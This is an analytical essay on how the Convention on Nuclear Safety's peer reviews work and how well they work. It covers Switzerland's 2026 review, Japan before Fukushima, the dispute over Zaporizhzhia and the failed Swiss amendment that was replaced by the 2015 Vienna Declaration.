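Article 27 lets states protect personal, commercial and security information, and makes the debates on national reports confidential. Only the parties and invited intergovernmental organisations may attend those debates. This excludes campaign groups and journalists, though journalists may attend the opening session and the adoption of the final Summary Report. The Summary Report can name countries that failed to submit a national report, but under the guidelines it does not attribute safety concerns to particular countries.

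The Secretariat publishes each national report within 90 days after the review meeting unless the country objects. The findings on each country go into a Country Review Report, which is shared with all the parties but not automatically with the public.

If parties disagree about what the Convention means or how to apply it, Article 29 requires them to consult at a meeting of the parties. It does not provide for a court or, unlike the agreement on Nigeria's research reactor, for arbitration.

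### One review cycle, from 2024 to 2026

| Date | Step in the tenth cycle |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | The parties form seven country groups and elect officers |
| 1 September 2025 | Deadline for national reports |
| 15 December 2025 | Deadline for written questions and comments |
| 16 March 2026 | Deadline for written answers |
| About 30 March | Officials called rapporteurs circulate draft findings |
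| 13–17 April | The country groups meet in Vienna |
| 20–24 April | All parties meet in plenary and adopt the Summary Report |

The current guidelines sort the parties into four categories, from large nuclear programmes to countries that report only on emergency preparedness. The IAEA's *《核安全公约》审议过程细则* (2025), the Chinese edition of these guidelines, describes the random draw that spreads each category across the groups. If three of the seven largest programmes land in one group, the draw starts again. This process makes neighbours with similar reactors and shared political interests less likely to review only one another.

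The regulator usually coordinates the national report. In France, plant operators and government departments contributed, and in the United States an industry body wrote one section. Every party can read all the reports on a secure website and ask any country questions, including countries outside its own group.

In the group session, the country gives a presentation and answers the written questions. The group then discusses the country's responses and agrees on the Country Review Report by consensus. The rapporteur and the other officers come from countries outside the group, but the reviewed country is a member, so it normally has to agree to a finding, or at least not object.

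The group can make four kinds of finding:

| Finding | Meaning | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | A difficult issue that may demand more than day-to-day work, or a weakness that needs fixing | Switzerland needs a national strategy for nuclear skills |
| Suggestion | An action needed to improve how the country implements the Convention | None for Switzerland |
| Good practice | A new or revised practice that contributes significantly to safety, has worked in at least one country, is not yet widespread and would suit similar programmes | The French industry's plan for future staffing |
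| Area of good performance | An effective practice that is a significant accomplishment for that country, even if others already do it | Switzerland's rapid start on dismantling the Mühleberg plant |

The definition of a challenge covers both a demanding project and a safety weakness. This makes the term easier for governments to accept, but a reader who sees only the number of challenges cannot tell how many are weaknesses.

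### Switzerland's review

Switzerland has four operating power reactors and is dismantling a fifth. The *Tenth National Report*, by the Swiss regulator ENSI, goes through the Convention article by article. The chapter on siting, for example, covers earthquakes, floods and extreme weather. Other parties sent Switzerland 101 questions. It answered all of them on time and sent 107 of its own.

Switzerland's group had 14 members, but only four of the others had nuclear power plants: China, Mexico, South Africa and the United States. ENSI and the operator of the Leibstadt plant both gave presentations. The operator described using robots and drones for inspections, and the possibility of 3D-printing spare parts that are hard to obtain.

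The previous review had identified one challenge for Switzerland, a shortage of qualified staff. A ban on new nuclear plants made it harder to maintain skills, just as decommissioning created more work. Switzerland replied that ENSI had added the equivalent of 20 full-time employees since 2022 and paired some staff nearing retirement with their successors. A Swiss study had found little risk of losing skills over the next five to ten years, but recommended national strategies for the longer term.

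According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Switzerland* (2026), the group closed the challenge and set a new one: to establish "an overarching national competence strategy for all stakeholders". The issue therefore remained, although the record shows one challenge out of one closed. The new challenge is more useful because it is specific enough for the next review to check. It also closely follows a gap that Swiss authorities and companies had already identified.

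The group identified no good practices and four areas of good performance, including Switzerland's regular updates of its natural hazard analyses. It concluded that Switzerland complied with the procedural articles, which require it to submit a report, attend the meeting and answer questions. The group's report describes Swiss reactor safety in some detail but contains no conclusion on whether Switzerland complies with the articles on design or operation.

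ENSI published the findings, although the report is marked "Restricted". In ENSI's *CNS Review Meeting 2026* (2026), Director General Marc Kenzelmann welcomed the result as evidence of a high level of safety and said the challenge showed a continuing need to invest in expertise. As with the Dutch mission's finding on staffing, the regulator gained outside support for something it already wanted.

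France received more than 240 questions and sent its own to more than 80 countries, according to the French regulator ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The review identified one good practice in France, an industry plan to anticipate staffing needs, the same area in which Switzerland received its challenge. If the process works as intended, Swiss officials will study the French plan before they report again for the April 2029 meeting.

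### How the incentives are supposed to work

The Convention relies on a series of small costs and rewards:

| Step | What a government wants to avoid | What it can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Looking indifferent to safety | A reputation for responsibility and access to other regulators |
| Writing the report | Having to admit a gap or leave an article unanswered | A reason for ministries and operators to agree on improvements |
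| Answering questions | A weak answer that all parties can read | Advice from countries with the same problem |
| Group session | A challenge or suggestion | Recognition for good work |
| Plenary and publication | Criticism in front of other governments or at home | Praise to publicise, or support for a larger budget |
| Next review | Explaining why nothing has changed | Closure of an earlier finding |

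In this theory, a government weighs the cost of an improvement, *C*, against the value it places on the added safety, *S*. Without the Convention, it acts only if *S* is greater than *C*. The review adds *R*, the value of the embarrassment avoided and the praise, advice or domestic support gained, so the government acts if *S + R* is greater than *C*.

The Convention therefore changes the decision only when the cost lies between *S* and *S + R*. The cost of running a training programme or writing a missing procedure may well fall in that range. The cost of closing a reactor that supplies a tenth of a country's electricity probably does not, unless the government was already close to closing it. *R* also depends on whether the reviewers notice the problem and whether anyone whose opinion matters to the government hears about it.

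Harsher consequences would increase the pressure on members, but could also deter governments with unsafe reactors from joining. In March 1994 a resolution in the US Senate called for a ban on exporting nuclear power technology to countries that did not abide by the convention. Stoiber said the treaty was meant to help countries reach an acceptable level of safety, "not necessarily to punish them". Without such a ban, a government risks little by joining or by ignoring a finding.

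The negotiators also expected the reviews to serve two partly conflicting purposes. An American representative wanted a mandatory process to put pressure on countries with weak safety programmes, while Jankowitsch and Flakus hoped for a "learning and self-educating mechanism". Learning depends on officials admitting what has gone wrong, which they are less likely to do if it will embarrass them. Confidential debates make it safer for officials to be candid but reduce the pressure on their countries. A government can restore some of that pressure by publishing its own findings, as Switzerland did, but governments with the worst findings have the least reason to publish them.

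## Judging whether the Convention's reviews work

At the tenth review meeting, in April 2026, 87 of the Convention's 98 parties attended, more than ever. Thirteen parties filed no national report, eleven filed late and 33 asked no written questions, according to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026). The other parties asked 5,481 questions, of which 79 went unanswered. Evidence that the Convention achieves its purpose of making reactors safer is much harder to find than these participation figures.

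### Who takes part

The 2026 report lists parties by name, so readers can separate the 37 with nuclear power plants from the 61 without. The 37 include countries that are still building their first plant or have closed their last one, and the 61 include Euratom.

| April 2026 | With plants (37) | Without plants (61) |
|---|---|---|
| Attended | 37 | 50 |
| Filed a national report | 37 | 48 |
| Filed it late | 1 | 10 |
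| Asked no written questions | 2 | 31 |
| Did not answer their questions | 1 | 2 |

Every party with a nuclear power plant attended and filed a report, though China filed late. Mexico asked no questions, and neither did Kazakhstan, whose only power reactor closed in 1999. When Mali or Benin sends no report, the other parties lose some information about emergency planning but none about reactors.

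Bangladesh is a more worrying case. It is building its first nuclear power plant, but it was one of the three parties that did not answer the written questions they received. It had also missed its country group session at the previous meeting, according to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2023). A country about to start its first reactor probably has more to gain from foreign regulators' questions than almost any other country.

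Participation was better in 2017. Jammal (2017), in *Report of the President of the Review Meeting*, recorded only one missing report, from Libya.

| Review meeting | Parties | Attended | No report | Late report | No written questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 61 | 55 | 4 | Not given | Not given |
| 2017 | 80 | 77 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| 2023 | 91 | 81 | 8 | 9 | 30 |
| 2026 | 98 | 87 | 13 | 11 | 33 |

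The Convention's growth explains only part of the decline. Six of the 13 parties that filed no report in 2026 had joined after the 2017 meeting. All of the other seven except Libya had reported in 2017 and later stopped. The pandemic may have contributed, because it led the parties to cancel the 2020 meeting and left six years between reviews.

At a special session in 2017, delegates discussed why countries without nuclear plants took so little part. They said that some governments had more urgent uses for their money, some officials did not understand the Convention's obligations, and qualified staff were scarce. Some countries had no law establishing an independent regulator, so it was unclear who should write the report. The delegates proposed workshops and help from more experienced countries, but participation has since fallen.

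Attendance does not guarantee a useful review either. In 2017 local diplomats gave the presentations for Mexico, Peru and Niger without enough technical support; Peru's regulator had stayed at home because of a natural disaster. Several other countries gave presentations very similar to their 2014 ones. Some groups agreed on their findings after some members had left, and the meeting's officers decided that the rules required no quorum.

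### What the counts miss

In 2026 the country groups recorded 164 challenges (down from 201 in 2023), 57 suggestions (down from 61) and 22 good practices (up from 15). Challenges might have fallen because countries had fewer problems, but the parties had also shortened the group sessions, which left less time to find them.

Not every challenge points to a weakness. For example, ASNR reported that the review identified two key issues for France: handling several applications for new reactors at once, and deciding whether existing reactors can run beyond 60 years.

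Comparisons between countries are no more reliable, because the groups judge differently. The parties had introduced checklists for identifying good practices and areas of good performance, but in 2026 they still noticed that methods and outcomes differed among the groups. A country with one good practice may have had a more generous group than a country with none. In 2017 the groups applied the definition of a good practice so strictly that they recognised only four at the whole meeting.

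Countries answered about 96 percent of questions on time in both 2023 and 2026, but this rate doesn't measure how hard the questions were or how good the answers were. In 2023 the parties complained that some answers had no technical substance. Ukraine, while fighting a war, asked 276 questions in the latest cycle, about one in twenty of the total.

### Looking for changes at the plants

Better evidence would be a plant or regulation that a country changed because of a review. The Dutch and Swiss cases come close but are inconclusive, because the Dutch government relied on the treaty's text rather than a review finding, and the Swiss regulator already knew it needed more staff.

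The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Sweden* (2026) records that the Swedish regulator had appointed an education strategist, begun a training portal and expanded its operations in Gothenburg to recruit specialists. These changes are again hard to attribute to the Convention, because Sweden would have needed more nuclear staff anyway.

As with IRRS missions, much of the benefit may come from the self-assessment beforehand. Mikuláš Turner, Slovakia's national contact for the Convention, said in *The Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2024), a thirtieth-anniversary article, that self-assessment and peer review together helped his country find areas to improve. This is plausible, because an official who finds a gap while drafting the report can fix it before other countries review it. Such early fixes would explain why outsiders find so few clear cases of benefit, but they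 would also make the benefit almost impossible to verify.

The prospect of joining the European Union had a much more visible effect than the Convention's reviews on the Soviet-designed reactors that prompted the treaty. Between 2002 and 2009, Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia closed eight of them because the EU had made closure a condition of membership. The EU also helped pay for the decommissioning. Lithuania had been getting about 70 percent of its electricity from the two reactors it closed. Armenia, which was not a candidate for membership, still runs a reactor closely related to some of those that closed. It has taken part in the Convention's reviews and upgraded the plant, so the reviews may have helped there, but they did not bring about a closure.

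Researchers can't easily isolate the Convention's effect by comparing members with non-members, because Iran is the only non-member with an operating power reactor. Comparing countries before and after they joined doesn't solve the problem, since many were also receiving IAEA missions, visits from other operators and foreign aid. Legal scholars have therefore mostly analysed the treaty's design instead of measuring its results.

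Another approach is to ask the parties, as the US Government Accountability Office did for *Nuclear Safety* (2010). It surveyed them between October and December 2009 and interviewed American and foreign officials. Most of the parties that responded thought the Convention helped strengthen safety. They particularly valued the duties to have a strong, independent regulator and to report every three years. Some were concerned about limited public access and about countries that lacked the resources to take part.

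The survey shows that many participants valued the process, which matters because governments pay for it and could send fewer people. But the survey is weak evidence that plants became safer. Only half of the recipients replied, according to GAO (2010), so a bare majority of respondents would be little more than a quarter of those asked. The respondents were also describing a process they took part in.

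GAO recommended that the United States encourage parties to include performance measures in their national reports, so that readers could track progress. The NRC (2010) told the Senate in July of that year how it planned to respond. The summary of the 2026 meeting still gives the number of questions and findings but no measures of plant safety.

### Japan before 2011

Japan is the hardest case for defenders of the reviews. It had 54 power reactors and a large, well-educated technical staff, regularly took part in the review meetings, and had invited an IRRS mission, but the Fukushima accident still happened in March 2011.

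Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, wrote safety guides and checked NISA's work. In its reports to the Convention, Japan presented this arrangement as an adequate separation between regulating nuclear power and promoting it.

The IRRS mission of June 2007 praised Japan's legal framework as comprehensive. It regarded NISA as effectively independent of the ministry's energy agency but said the law could reflect this more clearly. It also advised Japan to clarify how NISA and the Commission divided their work. The mission raised the right subjects, but its mild wording gave the Japanese government little reason to hurry. No follow-up mission took place before the accident.

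The next review meeting, in April 2008, was the last before Fukushima. According to the Convention's *Summary Report of the 4th Review Meeting of the Contracting Parties* (2008), countries reported "a high degree of compliance" and safety at plants appeared satisfactory. The delegates warned against complacency and noted that in some countries, which they did not name, the separation between the regulator and the promoters of nuclear energy might not be fully effective. Because the group discussions were confidential, outsiders can't tell whether anyone pressed Japan on this point.

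Japanese rules had meanwhile fallen behind international practice. The IAEA's 2000 design standard required designers to consider severe accidents, whereas Japan's 1992 guidance left precautions against them largely to operators. Under a Japanese design guide from 1990, plants did not need to be prepared for a long loss of all AC power because engineers could be expected to restore it, but doing so at Fukushima Daiichi took more than a week.

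Emergency planning was out of date too. In 2002 the IAEA began to require a zone close to each large plant where authorities would be ready to evacuate people before a release or soon after it began. The Nuclear Safety Commission considered adopting this in 2006, but gave way when NISA objected that it would alarm the public. Japan kept its planning zone of 8 to 10 kilometres, and in 2011 the government had to evacuate everyone within 20 kilometres of Fukushima Daiichi.

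A commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded in July 2012 that the Fukushima Daiichi accident was man-made. It found that the regulators had come to serve the interests of the companies they supervised and had resisted aligning Japanese rules with international ones. The regulator NISA and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching ground level at the plant could cut off all power. The IAEA's 2015 report on the accident found that Japanese rules did not match international practice on severe accidents, periodic safety reviews, the reassessment of natural hazards and safety culture. In a 2012 study for the Carnegie Endowment, James Acton and Mark Hibbs argued that TEPCO might have foreseen the danger if it and NISA had followed international practice.

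Foreign reviewers could not have discovered some of this. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the main buildings stood at about 10 metres, but it gave NISA that result only four days before the disaster. Reviewers who depend on a government's account cannot find something that the government does not know. The delegates of 2008 had acknowledged that they relied on the accuracy of each country's information and did not review individual plants.

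But any foreign regulator could have read about Japan's other weaknesses before the Fukushima accident: severe accident measures were voluntary, emergency zones were small, and the nuclear regulator, NISA, was part of the economy ministry. Japan made severe accident measures compulsory and created an independent regulator only after the accident, so either reviewers did not press these points or Japan was able to disregard them. Its record therefore counts more heavily against the reviews than a failure to foresee the tsunami would, although the reviews may still have had an effect in countries whose governments were more willing to listen.

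Confidence in the reviews did not collapse immediately after the Fukushima Daiichi accident. The fifth meeting took place in April 2011, while workers were still trying to bring the reactors under control, and 61 of the 72 parties attended (IAEA, 2011). They said they were re-examining their plants' defences against extreme natural events. This time a review meeting coincided with rapid action at many plants, but the accident was obviously the cause.

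### Who may report on Zaporizhzhia

The Convention assumes it is clear which country is responsible for a plant. In March 2022 Russian forces seized Ukraine's six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe, and Ukraine's regulator can no longer inspect it.

In its national report for the 2026 meeting, Russia wrote that the plant had passed to its jurisdiction. Twenty-six EU states and Euratom rejected this in a written statement, which Ukraine and ten other countries supported. They argued that Russia was preventing Ukraine from meeting ten articles of the Convention, including those on inspection, staffing and emergency plans. They also opposed restarting the reactors, because the site did not have enough cooling water, reliable outside power or regular maintenance.

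Britain went further and asked the meeting to reject the Russian reporting. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) argued that only Ukraine may report on the plant under Article 4, which obliges each party to carry out its duties through its own national law. In Britain's view, a state that neither lawfully owns nor regulates a plant cannot report on it credibly. The argument is sound, because the review process would reward the capture of a plant if reporting on it helped a country establish a claim to it.

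The meeting did not settle the question, because the parties adopt the Summary Report by consensus and both Russia and Ukraine are parties. After what ASNR described as lively discussions, they agreed on a sentence about "one Contracting Party" that could only partially fulfil its obligations because it had lost control of an installation in an armed conflict. A footnote adds that some parties disagreed about the reporting on the plant. The report names Ukraine only in the attendance list. At the same meeting, Russia gave one of the three presentations in a session on strengthening national regulators.

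The parties had found it no easier in 2023. The summary adopted that year referred to "the situation in Ukraine" but did not mention the seizure of the plant. In the *Joint Like-Minded Statement at the Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting* (2023), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), 41 parties regretted that the summary did not accurately reflect what every country group had discussed. In 2026 the EU states welcomed the fact that the summary at least mentioned the problem. The difficulty also arises under the separate convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste, where Euratom made a similar statement at a meeting.

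Grossi, the IAEA's director general, asked delegates in 2026 to take geopolitical disputes elsewhere and keep to technical matters. The advice has some merit, since Russia runs more than thirty reactors at home and other countries benefit from being able to ask about them. But the loss of regulatory control over six reactors is also a serious technical matter. The consensus rule kept Russia in the review, but it also meant that the report could not plainly describe what had happened to Europe's largest nuclear plant.

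### Critics, defenders and the changes of 2026

Critics complain that the reviews are too polite, and the few available figures give some support to this view. In 2026 the groups made 57 suggestions to the 79 parties that gave presentations, an average of less than one each. The official summaries describe the discussions as frank, but people who did not attend cannot verify this.

Defenders of the Convention can fairly reply that its negotiators never meant to create an inspectorate. The IAEA describes the Convention as putting consensus and participation first. By that standard, falling participation among countries without nuclear plants is a failure, even if it matters little for reactor safety.

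The parties have made real progress in reducing secrecy by making publication the default for national reports. They agreed that the IAEA would publish the reports after the 2017 meeting unless a country objected, and the number of countries with a public report rose from 36 to 78, according to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention*. The findings on each country are still not published by default.

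Secrecy also makes it harder to improve participation. A technical study found that delegates could join some group sessions by video, which would have helped countries that can't afford to send experts to Vienna for two weeks. In 2023 the parties decided against allowing this because of the risk to confidentiality. That worry is reasonable when a country is discussing weaknesses at its reactors, but much less convincing when the country has no reactors. The parties could start by allowing video in sessions about countries without reactors.

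Anna Bradford, who heads the IAEA's division for the safety of nuclear installations, has warned that the growing number of parties strains the review process. In 2024 the parties agreed on shorter sessions and a new way of forming the groups. At the 2026 meeting they discussed nine further proposals and made mostly modest decisions. They will write down how their working group on procedures operates, tidy the three sets of guidelines and add explanations to a data form. They also asked the Secretariat to continue training countries that struggle to take part and to allow for absences when it plans the next timetable.

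A proposal by France, Japan and Canada to discuss which types of reactor should count as a "nuclear installation" could have larger consequences. Floating plants, such as the one Russia has operated in the Arctic since 2019, are still outside the treaty. The parties agreed only to consider, at their next organisational meeting, how to take up the subject.

They also decided to survey members on how well the review process works, focusing on the latest changes. The survey should show whether delegates find the checklists useful and the shorter sessions long enough, but it will not show whether the reviews make reactors safer. To find that out, the parties would have to follow each challenge from one meeting to the next and record what the country changed, when, and whether it had already planned the change. Only 37 parties have plants, so this would not be an enormous task.

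## Trying to strengthen the Convention after Fukushima

Before the Fukushima accident, the Convention's reviews had not brought Japan's rules up to international practice. Afterwards, several governments argued that reporting and peer pressure were not enough. In 2011 they tried to make outside reviews compulsory, and from 2013 they tried to add a stricter safety objective to the Convention, but both attempts ended in non-binding commitments.

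### The Action Plan of 2011

Yukiya Amano, then director general of the IAEA, presented his proposals to a ministerial conference in Vienna in June 2011. The boldest was for the Agency to review randomly chosen power plants, for example one in ten worldwide over three years. It would share the reports with all member states and send follow-up missions. Amano suggested that governments consent in advance, which would avoid amending any treaty. The proposals had broad support at the conference, according to the IAEA (2011), and the ministers asked him to draft an action plan.

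Voluntary missions let a government offer its best plant or none at all, a weakness that random selection would have fixed. The Agency would have reviewed roughly 15 of the world's approximately 440 reactors a year, and every operator would have had some reason to prepare.

Russia and Switzerland wanted to go further and make both the reviews and the IAEA standards compulsory, according to the Carnegie Endowment analysis *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015). China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

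The Agency then weakened its plan draft by draft. An early version still had the target of reviewing ten percent of reactors in three years, according to Dahl's *UN atom body wants wider nuclear safety checks*. The target and the random selection were gone by the third draft, dated 29 August. In the second draft, countries would "commit to periodically invite peer reviews", but in the third the Agency only "strongly encouraged" them to host reviews voluntarily, according to Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011). The second draft also had every country with nuclear power hosting at least one review of an operating plant within three years, to which the third added the word "voluntarily".

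The Agency also deleted a sentence that described carrying out the plan as a significant step forward in nuclear safety. Amano used the same phrase two weeks later, when the Board of Governors approved the plan on 13 September. All 35 Board members voted for it, although the German envoy regretted that it did not fully meet his country's expectations (Kimball 2011, *'Too weak'*). Switzerland called it "a considerable step backwards" from what many states had wanted in June. Diplomats blamed this mainly on American pressure, according to Energy Daily's *Post Fukushima UN action plan approved*, but India, Pakistan and China had also insisted on the primary role of national authorities. The General Conference endorsed the plan unanimously on 22 September.

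### How the Swiss amendment reached a conference

The parties to the Convention held an extraordinary meeting on the Fukushima accident from 27 to 31 August 2012. According to the American Nuclear Society, they rewrote their guidance on national reports and reviews and set up a working group to consider stronger measures, including amendments. They also agreed that plants should be designed, built and operated to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid off-site contamination, and that regulators should use these objectives to find improvements at existing plants.

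In December 2013 Switzerland proposed adding almost the same idea to Article 18, the Convention's article on design and construction, the main difference being that "should" became "shall". The proposal's opponents had therefore already accepted most of its content in a non-binding form. According to ENSI's *Switzerland achieves majority in favour of improving the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2014), Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss regulator, lobbied other countries and found widespread agreement on the content but resistance to changing the treaty. He replied that states normally amend treaties when circumstances change. The parties had never amended the Convention.

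Another Swiss idea would have stopped countries from building more "Generation II" reactors, a term for designs from roughly the 1970s and 1980s. It was dropped in early discussions because the term was too ambiguous, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*.

At their sixth review meeting, which ended on 4 April 2014, the parties voted by a two-thirds majority to send the amendment to a diplomatic conference. American officials complained that the Europeans had ambushed them by calling the vote, Bloomberg reported in *U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response*. Switzerland had consulted people from more than 50 countries before proposing the amendment, so the idea itself is unlikely to have surprised the Americans.

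### The arithmetic of Article 32

Article 32 of the Convention sets three hurdles for an amendment. The Convention had 77 parties in February 2015, and 69 had attended the 2014 meeting:

| Step | Rule | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Send the proposal to a diplomatic conference | Two-thirds of the parties present and voting, with at least half of all parties present | 46, if all 69 voted |
| Adopt the amendment | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of all parties | 52 of 77 |
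| Bring it into force | Ratification by three-quarters of the parties | 58 of 77 |

The last two numbers fall to 51 and 57 without Euratom, which is a party but has no vote beyond those of its member states. At the first step, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. At the second step, so does an absence, because the rule counts all parties, not just those present.

The 28 EU members and Switzerland could have supplied 29 votes, so they needed 23 more. This was within reach, since many other parties had no reactors and stricter rules would have cost them nothing. Ratification would have been harder, because 20 parties could have kept the amendment out of force by not ratifying it. Hibbs pointed to the treaty on the physical protection of nuclear material, whose parties had adopted an amendment in 2005 that was still not in force ten years later. That amendment took effect in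 May 2016.

Even with 58 ratifications, the amendment would have bound only the countries that ratified it. If France had ratified and the United States had not, France would have had to report on how it applied the new objective to each of its old reactors. The United States would have reported only under the original text, including the Article 6 duty to make reasonably practicable improvements. The two countries could have been in the same review group and answered questions under different rules.

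Wanner thought this outcome likely if Switzerland forced a vote. He explained in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety* that the countries willing to ratify were those without nuclear plants and those whose law already contained the requirement. Many of the world's reactors would have remained exempt. Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna and president of the conference, warned delegates against a "two tiered, two speed" system. *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov, head of the Russian delegation* (2015) lists the Convention's "integrity" among the main results of the conference.

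But two tiers of duties are not always worse than one low tier. Countries that did not ratify the amendment would have kept all their existing duties, and other governments could have pressed them to ratify later. Under the general law of treaties, a state that joins after an amendment has taken effect is normally bound by the amended text unless it declares otherwise. The Convention has gained 21 parties since 2015, including Egypt, which is building its first nuclear power plant. Some of these states might have taken on the stricter duty simply by joining.

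### The case for the amendment and the objections

The regulators' association WENRA described the European supporters' aim as ruling out accidents that make whole areas uninhabitable for long periods. The supporters also had grounds to doubt that the existing reviews were strong enough. Documents obtained by Bloomberg show that other countries urged Japan in 2008 to review how well its reactors would withstand earthquakes. A binding objective would at least have given reviewers a more definite requirement to hold a government to.

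The Europeans also had less to lose. Their regulators had long required operators to keep upgrading old plants, and Hibbs noted that tightly regulated electricity markets had made the cost bearable. American operators, who faced more competition, had made fewer expensive design changes and relied more on cheaper measures that they and their regulator considered effective.

After Fukushima, French spending on reactor safety was much higher than American companies' planned spending. The French utility EDF was spending about €10 billion ($13 billion at the time) on 59 reactors, including bunkers for backup power and emergency cooling. American companies expected to spend about $3 billion on around 100 reactors, largely for portable generators and reserves of cooling water. That is roughly $220 million per reactor in France and $30 million in the United States. The two totals come from different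 officials and may not count the same things, but a gap that large explains much of the disagreement over strengthening the Convention.

American experts acknowledged that many older units, already under pressure from cheap natural gas, might have to close if the Convention required major reconstruction. The NRC's backfit rule, which requires the regulator to show that an upgrade is worth its cost, would also have been hard to reconcile with a treaty duty to apply the same objectives to old and new plants.

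It is doubtful that the Swiss text required such reconstruction. It set an objective and called for "appropriate" improvements, so a government could have argued that a very expensive change was not appropriate. Some opponents complained instead that nobody could tell what the duty to upgrade meant in engineering terms. This was a fair objection to a binding text, because the parties would have had to settle the meaning later. Reactor vendors were already worried about how they would settle it. Westinghouse's AP1000 is designed to hold a molten core inside the reactor vessel, whereas the French EPR has a "core catcher" underneath. According to Hibbs, vendors urged their governments to make sure that no interpretation would favour a competitor.

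Opponents also argued that ratification would take years and delay improvements. Wanner himself believed that domestic reasons would have kept many countries from ratifying the amendment. The United States was probably one of them, since two-thirds of its Senate must consent to a treaty. But governments can upgrade their plants without waiting for other countries to ratify, so the delay was a stronger argument against relying on the amendment alone than against adopting it.

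A senior American official told Nasralla (2015), in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*, that ratifying the amendment would have distracted the parties from getting every member to participate fully in the reviews. Some diplomats also feared that a more punishing treaty would put off countries that were already reluctant. These worries were reasonable, although members could have stayed in the Convention without accepting the amendment. Participation by countries without nuclear plants has declined since 2017 even without the amendment.

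US officials objected partly because they believed that adopting the amendment would give other countries the impression that the United States took safety less seriously. This explains why the United States worked to prevent the amendment instead of simply declining to ratify it. A binding text would have put some pressure even on countries outside it, which its supporters hoped for and its opponents wanted to avoid.

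Russia's position is harder to explain, because it had proposed compulsory reviews and standards in 2011. By October 2014 its envoy was praising his American counterpart for arguing against the Swiss plan, despite the crisis over Ukraine. Russia exported more reactors than any other country and still ran several of the Chernobyl type, so it had commercial and domestic reasons for caution. China and India reportedly gave the plan some support, since meeting the objective costs less in a new reactor than in an old one. Wanner nevertheless said that a vote would not have secured the consent of China, India or the United States.

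### The Vienna Declaration beside the Swiss text

A working group under Grossi met eight times between July 2014 and February 2015. Its members agreed that the conference should decide by consensus. Article 32 allows a vote if every effort at consensus fails, so by giving up the vote the parties in effect gave each country a veto. The group concluded that the amendment could not pass and drafted a political declaration to replace it.

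Seventy-one parties attended the conference on 9 February 2015, according to the attendance list in the summary report of the Convention on Nuclear Safety conference. They adopted the Vienna Declaration the same day. The two texts differ as follows:

| Subject | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | A duty for every party that ratifies | Principles to guide the parties "as appropriate" |
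| New plants | Prevent accidents, limit their effects and avoid releases "causing long-term off-site contamination" | Prevent accidents, mitigate such releases, and avoid early releases or ones that require long-term protective measures |
| Existing plants | The same objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants" | Regular safety assessments throughout a plant's life, to find improvements oriented towards the objective |
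| Which improvements | "Appropriate" ones | "Reasonably practicable or achievable" ones, in a timely manner |
| IAEA standards | No mention | National rules "are to take into account" the relevant standards |
| Follow-up | The Convention's ordinary reports | A specific account in each national report, and a review of national criteria in 2017 |

For new plants, the Declaration is about as demanding as the amendment and somewhat more precise. Early releases matter because people may not have time to leave. The wording on contamination is softer, since the parties would "mitigate" what the Swiss wanted to avoid. But they still undertake to avoid any release large enough to require long-term measures such as resettlement.

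The main concession concerned existing plants. The Swiss text set the same objectives for old reactors as for new ones and required operators of old reactors to make appropriate improvements. Under the Declaration, the operator regularly assesses the plant for improvements that would bring it closer to the objective and makes those that are reasonably practicable. A plant could fall well short of the objective for its whole life without breaching the Declaration, as long as better protection would cost too much. Article 6 of the Convention already required reasonably practicable improvements, so the Declaration mainly adds regular assessment and a clearer goal.

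The third principle of the IAEA's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2015) gives the agency's standards a larger role than either the Swiss amendment or the Convention, which refers to international guidelines only in its preamble. Governments that had refused in 1994 to write detailed standards into the treaty made a non-binding promise to take them into account, which a regulator can keep even if it rejects a standard after studying it.

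Even supporters of the amendment disagreed about the result. Wanner called it a success for Switzerland because the principles could take effect at once and covered the major nuclear countries. Grossi told reporters, "We tried to concentrate on what was achievable now." The French regulator, which had backed the amendment, considered the result a setback because it did not strengthen any state's legal obligations. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* criticized the Declaration for not requiring backup systems to contain contamination. The Swiss amendment did not mention such systems either, which supports the complaint that its wording could be read in different ways.

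### What the European Union made binding

The European Union had already put a similar objective into law. *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom*, adopted on 8 July 2014, amended an earlier directive on nuclear safety and quoted the findings the Convention's parties reached after Fukushima. Its main addition, Article 8a, follows WENRA's safety objectives for new reactors, according to the German Environment Ministry's *EU adopts amended directive on nuclear safety*.

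Article 8a requires plants to be designed, built and run to avoid two kinds of release, which it defines more exactly than the Declaration does. An early release requires emergency measures outside the site but leaves too little time to carry them out. A large release requires protective measures that cannot be limited in area or time. The objective applies in full to installations that first received a construction licence after 14 August 2014. For older installations, according to the text on EU Monitor, it is only a reference for "reasonably practicable safety improvements".

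The EU therefore bound itself to roughly what the Declaration later called for in all countries' old reactors. On its face, the Swiss amendment went further than the EU's own law. In January 2015 the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision issuing directives to the Commission for the negotiation of amendments* (2015) listed compatibility between any amendment and the directive as one aim of the talks. A compromise using the directive's wording for existing plants might have addressed some of the American fears about closures, but not the objection to ratifying anything.

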